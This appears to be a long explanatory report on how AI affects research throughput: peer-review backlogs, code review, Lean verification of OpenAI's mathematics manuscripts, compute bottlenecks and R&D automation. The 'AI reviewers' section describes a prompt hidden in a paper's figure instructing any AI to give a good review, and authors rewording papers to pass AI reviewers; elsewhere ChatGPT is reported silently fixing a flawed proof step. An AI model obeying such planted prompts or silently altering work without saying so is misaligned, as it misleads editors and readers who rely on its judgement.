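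Slow early trials also delay the improvement in success rates that would make AI most valuable. Most AI systems for drug design are trained mainly on data from cells and animals, which predict human responses imperfectly. Developers need human results to learn which predictions fail in people, so Teslo wants many more small, quick early trials. If such trials took one year instead of three, developers could correct their models three times as often.

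## Reviewing and verifying results

Before other researchers build on a result, someone besides its author normally checks it. Journals do this through peer review, in which a few researchers from the same field, usually unpaid, read a paper and advise the editor on whether to publish it. AI greatly reduces the effort needed to produce papers, code and proofs. Unless checking also becomes easier, it takes up a growing share of the effort behind each result that others can rely on.

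### A queue of papers

Suppose a journal's reviewers can handle 100 papers a month and authors send 90. If AI helps authors send 200, the backlog grows by 100 papers every month. After a year, 1,200 papers are waiting, and a new submission has to wait another year for review. The backlog stops growing only if the journal finds more reviewers, reviewers spend half as long on each paper, or editors reject half the papers without review.

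Delays start before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, papers arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others. If reviewers can handle 100 papers a month, a paper waits on average about three days for its decision when 90 arrive each month, and a month when 99 do.

Extra papers can also reduce the number of good results that get through. Suppose 30 of the original 90 papers are sound, but only 10 of the 110 extra ones. Authors now write 40 sound papers a month instead of 30. But if editors can't tell which are sound and pick 100 of the 200 at random, reviewers will see only about 20 of them. Making one task easier never slows research down in Jones's model, but it can here because weak papers use up the reviewers' time.

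### More papers and weaker signals

Editors can avoid this loss if they have a quick way to sort papers before review, and good writing used to help them do that. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that a statistical detector flagged as AI-assisted. Compared with similar authors, adopters then posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science and law).

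More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. They warn that editors may start to rely on authors' reputations instead.

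AI may not account for all of the rise in output. An author having a productive year posts more papers for the detector to flag, so some of the extra output could come from the good year rather than from AI. The data also end before AI could do much more of the research than just the writing.

The load on reviewers at the ICLR conference has grown. In 2024, reviewers wrote about 28,000 reviews, or nearly four per paper. The 2026 conference received about 19,500 papers and 76,000 reviews, again nearly four per paper. But Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that about a fifth of the 2026 reviews were entirely AI-generated. If so, people wrote about 60,000 reviews, roughly twice as many as two years earlier.

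Some organisations have tried to reduce the number of papers instead. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting surveys and opinion papers in computer science that had not already passed peer review, and in January 2026 it tightened its rules on who can vouch for new authors. The organisers of IJCAI-ECAI 2026, another AI conference, introduced a $100 fee for papers whose authors had other papers under submission. Such rules leave reviewers with fewer papers but don't help them judge the ones that remain.

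Software can catch some faults with little effort. Maxim Topaz and colleagues used AI to audit the references of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first weeks of 2026 cited a work that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. A journal could run this check on every submission, but it would not catch a wrong conclusion in a paper whose references are real.

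### Code review at a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

| | Before | April 2026 |
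| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share that developers merged into the code | 91% | 85% |

At the company He and colleagues studied, output per developer doubled in ten months, though they attribute only a 46% increase to AI in their main estimate. The company was also growing, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each of them. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. So the company avoided a growing backlog by reviewing each change less thoroughly and relying more on software.

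The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same mistakes, or both. But these measures miss bugs that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

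Research would probably cope less well than software development with less review. Developers can test code within minutes and undo a bad change the same day, whereas researchers may build on a wrong paper for years before anyone notices. The study is good evidence of how an organisation behaves when its reviewers cannot keep up, but weak evidence that a scientific field could safely give up a quarter of its human reviews.

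Research software already shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears if every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people account for it. For "fleet operators", the group with the lowest review rate, the share reviewed by people fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%.

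### What a Lean proof guarantees

Mathematicians can automate much of their checking. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a statement and the steps of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) lists a few commands that let an author skip a step or add an unproved assumption, but software can search for these.

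Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the author meant. Someone who wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might mistakenly state it only for numbers that are both even and odd. Lean would accept a one-line proof, because no such numbers exist.

Real translations contain subtler mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 statements into Lean by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

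AI can also help with this check. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, one model translated the Lean statement back into plain English, and another compared the result with the original. The comparison depends on a model's judgement, so it brings back the uncertainty that the kernel removes. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so a mathematician who trusts the kernel may have to check a page of statements and definitions instead of a hundred pages of argument.

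A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof, which could have misled a reader into trusting the original proof.

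Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In one lemma, the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five. They say the Lean code does not show the paper to be right, but they do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's methods still has to check the paper.

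### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, or roughly 1,100 hours for all 372. If an expert needed a month to check each family, the whole set would take 31 experts a year. There are many more mathematicians than that, but only a few specialists can judge any given result.

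Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code at first, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If both counts use the same base, OpenAI added Lean proofs for about 30 results in under eight weeks, and at that rate would need another year for the rest.

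Formal checking can be quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model found its Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Elsewhere, one obstacle is that Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacks many of the concepts that current research uses. An author can list the missing facts as assumptions and prove the rest, but people then have to check the assumptions.

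Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, instead credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

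*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the model's checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few mistakes have surfaced. This would be strong evidence if many experts had read the manuscripts closely. But many of the manuscripts are over 100 pages long, and *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have binned it as an editor. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total, but the share with errors could be much higher, since nobody has counted how many manuscripts have been fully checked.

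Closer checks of OpenAI's mathematics have found more errors, though mostly ones that authors could repair. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that the developers of OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve central problems. It found a significant mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the main conclusions survived revision. These preprints may not belong to the October release, but the result resembles what Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects of it. He told *Scientific American* that most of the proofs should turn out correct or fixable, and that some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

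Checking has delayed publication in one case. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The 1,147-page proof was still unpublished in November because a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

People also have to decide which results matter. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), Ying Xie searched 38 of the 372 families for new techniques that mathematicians could reuse, without certifying the proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent mathematicians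 who advised OpenAI on the release said their involvement did not validate the results, and called publication a first step towards understanding them.

### AI reviewers

Most research has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so an AI reviewer has to judge a paper much as a person would. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) compared comments by GPT-4, now an old model, with those of human reviewers at *Nature* journals. About 31% of GPT-4's points also appeared in a given human review, while two human reviews overlapped by about 29%. Human reviewers agree so little with one another that matching them is a weak test. The number of real errors a reviewer finds is a better measure.

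AI reviewers can be accurate about the errors they report. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained experts examined 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in proofs, and confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms, all because the judge had compared the proofs with a longer human version and marked them down for omitting a case that the statement didn't require. Accuracy of about 90% would save an expert a lot of time, but it doesn't show how many errors the judge missed, which matters more if nobody reads the proof afterwards.

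Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Nick Brown, who investigates faults in published research, found an instruction hidden in a paper's figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. It told any AI to give the paper a "balanced but ultimately good review". The publisher has since retracted the paper. At one conference, hidden prompts instead exposed reviews written by AI, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

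Journals can strip out hidden text, but it is harder to stop authors from testing many versions of a paper. Suppose a bad paper has a 5% chance of passing an AI review each time its author rewords it. An author with access to the same reviewer could test 50 versions before submitting and would have a 92% chance of finding one that passes. Human reviewers are too slow to be used this way. The method doesn't work on Lean's kernel either, because rewording a proof can't make a false statement true.

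### Checkers with the same blind spots

Running several AI reviews helps only if they miss different errors. The table assumes that one review misses 10% of errors. It compares reviews that miss errors independently with reviews by copies of one model, where 5% of all errors are invisible to every copy.

| Number of reviews | Errors missed, independent reviews | Errors missed, shared blind spot |
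| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, almost all of the benefit of adding reviews comes from the second one. Review helps even less if the same model also wrote the paper, because the model will already have fixed most of the errors it can detect, and most of those left will be ones it can't.

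*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a possible example, a manuscript on a 2022 conjecture in algebra. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify caught a second error that broke the proof again. OSVerify also runs on leading AI models, so the OpenAI tools may have missed these errors partly because of how they conducted their reviews, rather than because of limits on what such models can detect.

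A check that uses a different method from the original work is less likely to repeat the author's mistakes. Lean proofs and laboratory tests are examples, though laboratory tests take much longer. For data analysis, the economist Jason Fletcher suggests in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution* that a research assistant repeat the AI's analysis from scratch without using AI. But Fletcher might also tell the assistant roughly what answer to expect, and would at first assume that any difference was the assistant's mistake. This would speed up the work but make it a much weaker check, because an assistant who knows the AI's answer is likely to keep looking for errors until the two results agree.

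## Computing power and human judgement in AI research

Nearly all the steps in AI research take place on a computer, and none require cell cultures or patients. But the experiments use a great deal of computing power, and somebody has to decide which ones to run. Once AI writes the code, computing power and human judgement are the most likely bottlenecks.

### The steps once coding is cheap

A typical project tests a change to the way a company builds or trains its models.

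| Step | What it involves | What limits it once AI writes the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idea | Proposing the change | Choosing among more ideas than anyone can test |
| Code | Turning the idea into working software | Reviewing the code |
| Experiment | Training small models with and without the change | Chips, and the time each run takes |
| Analysis | Working out whether a difference is real | Repeat runs, and knowing which results to trust |
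| Decision | Pursuing, changing or dropping the idea | Judgement |
| Large training run | Using the changes that worked in a new model | Chips, and months of waiting |

Suppose a researcher used to spend four days coding each experiment and now gets the code in an hour. She can prepare dozens of experiments a week, but her company's chips can't run any more of them than before. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two of the limits in the table have already appeared at the company. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff who work with AI produce far more ideas and tools than Anthropic can pursue.

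A company can buy more chips, but that takes time and money. Whether thinking can substitute for chips matters most for a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms on a fixed stock of chips and each improvement speeds the next. Such a loop can keep accelerating only if more and better thinking makes up for the lack of new chips.

### Estimating σ inside AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between cognitive labour and experimental compute, the computing power used to run experiments. They used the idea production function, treating the quality of a company's algorithms as the stock of ideas. Research effort, R, combines experimental compute, K, and staff, H, through the CES formula. A fixed stock of chips therefore sets an upper limit on R if σ is below 1.

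Since nobody can observe R directly, Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what companies buy. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of chips and staff for the research it wants to do, which implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage and r the price of a unit of computing. If staff become twice as expensive relative to computing, a company with σ = 1 doubles its computing per employee. With σ = 2.58, it increases it sixfold.

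The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise mostly from job adverts and salary websites. Computing prices are rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on the computing used for experiments, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for experiments as for training its models. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

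Whitfill and Wu compare each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the result. The estimate could still be wrong if something else moved both wages and the use of computing. For example, better research tools might raise wages by making each researcher more valuable, and also let each researcher use more chips. To reduce this problem, they repeated the analysis using only the part of the price changes predictable from general wages for skilled workers in each company's area.

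### Computing power or frontier experiments

The equation above treats computing as equally useful whatever the size of a company's models. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a company with larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version therefore replaces raw computing with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs:

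E = x × K/T

T is the computing used for training. The number x shows how far a company can shrink an experiment and still learn what it needs. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is enough, x is 1,000. The equation for the companies' choices then gains a term for training:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + a constant

The table gives the estimates of σ from both versions.

| Data or method | σ with raw computing | σ with frontier experiments |
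| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

With raw computing, chips and staff are strong substitutes in the main estimate, and a software feedback loop looks possible. With frontier experiments, they are close to strict complements, and extra thinking adds almost nothing unless the company can run more experiments. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

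The estimate for frontier experiments stays near or below zero in every check, while the estimate for raw computing varies considerably. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the raw computing estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling on how much more thinking can speed up research. That ceiling would be high. If thinking and computing matter equally, unlimited thinking could still make research about 300 times as fast.

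Some invented numbers show how the same data can give both answers. Suppose that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold, and experimental compute per employee grows 400-fold. If the input is raw computing, companies responded very strongly to the tenfold fall in price by using 400 times as much per employee, so σ is log 400 / log 10, or 2.6.

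A frontier experiment, however, now needs 1,000 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The number of these experiments per employee has fallen to 400/1,000 of its earlier level, or by a factor of 2.5. Companies cut back little relative to the 100-fold rise in cost, so σ is log 2.5 / log 100, or 0.2. In both versions, spending on computing rises relative to pay. Economists interpret this as substitution when the input has become cheaper and as complementarity when it has become more expensive.

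The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu set experimental compute at a third of training compute and hold x fixed, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Any error in the training compute figures also enters both sides of the frontier equation, which tends to lower the estimate of σ.

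Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against the version with raw computing. If that version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely. The shared error weakens this argument. A company's own records of the number and size of its experiments would help more than another regression on public figures. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, much like the experiment Jones proposed.

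### Smaller, better chosen and cheaper experiments

Before these estimates, Epoch AI had used a σ of 0.7 from US manufacturing to argue that a shortage of computing would soon stop a software feedback loop. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He thinks σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The next table shows how much faster research becomes at different values of σ, with computing fixed and both inputs equally important at the start.

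| σ | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 1,000 | Thinking × 100,000 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking. They could shrink experiments, design them better, stop hopeless ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has much less to gain from such work. But these are informed guesses by people who have never had a thousand times as much thinking to work with.

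Davidson also objects to how Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure. Factory studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, while a feedback loop could change the ratio of thinking to computing many thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times.

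He concludes that computing would make little difference to a feedback loop until cognitive labour had grown about 100,000-fold, but the table is less favourable to his case. After a thousandfold increase in labour, research is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83, and both values are in the range he considers most likely.

Davidson also argues that thinking can increase the number of experiments even when experimental compute is fixed, as the loop assumes. If researchers halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

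The other side replies that better algorithms also improve the company's largest model. Whitfill and Wu note that an efficiency gain applying equally to experiments and training leaves K/T unchanged. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many experiments on last year's models, but no more than before on models near the new frontier.

Davidson replies that companies may not need experiments of that size, and points to the past decade. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that a shortage of large experiments need not stop progress, but weaker evidence that progress can accelerate, because companies were also hiring many more researchers over those years and progress stayed roughly steady.

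If frontier experiments are the only limit on AI progress, AI that can learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size makes progress ten times as fast. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep shrinking experiments, but some methods show their value only at large scale, as the transformer did.

Davidson's last argument, which he ranks as roughly the most important, is that a company needs only one way round the shortage, so progress depends on the best route, not the weakest. The company might, for example, improve the tools around a finished model or have models produce better training data. Nobody has measured how much progress any of these routes would allow, and each might stop producing gains after a few improvements.

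Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the shortage of computing, software progress within a single year will improve AI training as much as 100,000 times more computing would. Two economists at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, consider experiments, computing and data as possible limits. They do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

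### What AI companies measure

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and it may be slightly too low because some of the remaining lines are machine-generated code that nobody typed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code does not always mean better code.

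The company also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. There is good reason to doubt such polls. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample and the wording of the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

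Even if staff really produced four times as much, progress would not be four times as fast. If the supply of computing is fixed and computing and labour matter equally, progress becomes 1.6 times as fast with σ = 1/2, twice as fast with σ = 1, and 2.3 times as fast with Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58. If frontier experiments and labour are strict complements, progress does not speed up at all.

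In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's AI research and engineering on a scale from Epoch AI, which has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records and found that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large portions under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

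The underlying change may have been more gradual than the rise from 1% to 26% suggests. If Claude was already doing most of many tasks under close direction, a modest improvement could have moved them all past the index's threshold at about the same time. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the company makes progress. If that 26% of the work had taken 26% of the time and now took none, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 1.35 times. The speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest of the work. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it can do all of it.

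OpenAI had a different target, which was to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, according to *Automating AI Research* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Early that month, OpenAI published an update on its work on automating research, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Such a target is hard to check unless the company also says which tasks the intern must do and how much help it may have.

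Other measures would provide more information about bottlenecks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research spending goes to capital. The first measure would show whether researchers now spend most of the week reviewing code or waiting for chips. The second would give economists better data for estimating σ.

### Research questions without a score

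AI does best at research when it has a number to improve. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

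Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that came with no score, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for their own use of the model, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

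The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote two complete papers, though both exceeded the page limit. Kirgis et al. had to fix only one software bug for them, although nine of the 11 colleagues they had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Their judgement was much worse. The original researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets, often artificial or chosen by hand, and gave up on them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time arguing in a paper that the detector it had been looking for could not exist. AI reviewers repeatedly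 criticised the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new.

Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a lack of money did not stop them. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole sum in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying different hypotheses, which left little for developing the one it chose. That run also failed to make a new contribution.

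Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the graders' complaints about poor data and unsupported conclusions do not seem to reflect mere preferences about methods, and the AI reviewers made many of the same complaints. The results may also date quickly. The same model had done worse in trial runs without extended reasoning, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits that model's abilities in AI research.

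How much this matters for the pace of AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from questions without a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know that share. Many improvements to algorithms can be scored, for example by the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. But obtaining the score takes little computing only for small models, so somebody still has to judge which small gains justify a computing-intensive test at full size.

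### Research taste

AI researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. Anthropic describes it as including judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Better taste lessens the effect of the chip shortage. Like a better ranking of candidate molecules, it reduces the number of experiments each improvement takes, so researchers can make more improvements with the same chips.

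Anthropic has tried to measure one part of research taste. It found 129 moments in recorded sessions with Claude when one of its researchers took an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. This judge preferred the choice of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

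Anthropic had picked moments when researchers chose badly, so beating them half the time was not very hard. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% rate held for all bad choices and the 20% rate for all strong ones, the judge would prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in more than two thirds of cases. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were given the same test. But choosing the next step in someone else's project is a much smaller decision than choosing the project.

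Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks it may not need to. Ideas such as the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat, and AI is increasingly good at this work. On this view, AI without much taste could still improve AI, though more slowly than AI with good taste.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues counts against part of this argument. Their agents were attempting ordinary conference research, not a breakthrough like the transformer, and they failed because they chose weak tests and did not recognise when to start again. People will remain a bottleneck at AI companies too if routine progress there requires the same judgement, but they may not if it consists mainly of improving scores on existing metrics.

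Anthropic suggests that AI may lack taste only for a time, as it once lacked the ability to explain jokes. One way to teach taste would be to train models on the verdicts of AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues think this could bring quick progress if the reviewers can reliably recognise good research. Their own reviewers rightly rejected the agents' drafts, but both papers were bad, so reviewers that rejected everything would have done just as well. Reviewers also need to learn which ideas succeed, which for many ideas in AI research requires running the experiment.

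## Economic growth when some research tasks are never automated

Automating half of a laboratory's tasks speeds up its research once. Over decades, though, machines can keep taking over tasks, and the ideas they help find can improve the machines. Growth may then return to its old rate, settle at a higher one, or keep accelerating. The outcome depends largely on the human share of research tasks, the fraction that people still do.

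Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out what follows when σ is below 1. In their model, people use existing ideas to make goods, while researchers and machines together find new ideas. If machines are plentiful enough, only the researchers limit progress, and effective research effort becomes

R = S × h^(−1/(1−σ))

where S is the number of researchers and h is the human share. With σ = 1/2, this is S/h², so halving the human share makes research effort four times as large. Each remaining task gets twice as many researchers, which doubles the effort. Those tasks are also only half as large a part of each project as before, which doubles it again.

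As in the simple idea production function, the long-run growth rate of ideas is the growth rate of R divided by 1 − φ.

### A human share that stops shrinking

If people always do 5% of research tasks, R can grow only as fast as the number of researchers once machines do the other 95%. If that number rises by 1% a year and φ is −2, ideas grow by about 0.33% a year. Their long-run growth rate would be the same if machines did none of the tasks.

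A permanent bottleneck rules out permanently faster growth, but the one-time gain can still be enormous. With σ = 1/2 and unlimited machines, effective research effort becomes 1/0.05², or 400, times as large. The stock of ideas ends up 7.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been, equivalent to about 600 years of progress at 0.33% a year. Much of this gain would come early. If the machines all arrived at once, the stock of ideas would be 3.5 times its original size after ten years.

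Some tasks look likely to stay with people for a long time. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. These come from the wider economy, and the list for research would be different.

### A human share that shrinks for ever

Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year. The human share of tasks halves about every 35 years but never reaches zero. With σ = 1/2, automation alone raises effective research effort by 2%/(1 − σ) = 4% a year. Adding 1% more researchers a year brings the growth in research effort to 5%. Dividing by 3 gives growth in ideas of 1.67% a year, five times the rate without automation.

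The table gives the long-run growth of ideas for other values, still with 1% more researchers a year and φ = −2.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 3/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 1.00% | 1.67% |
| 2% | 1.29% | 1.67% | 3.00% |
| 5% | 2.71% | 3.67% | 7.00% |

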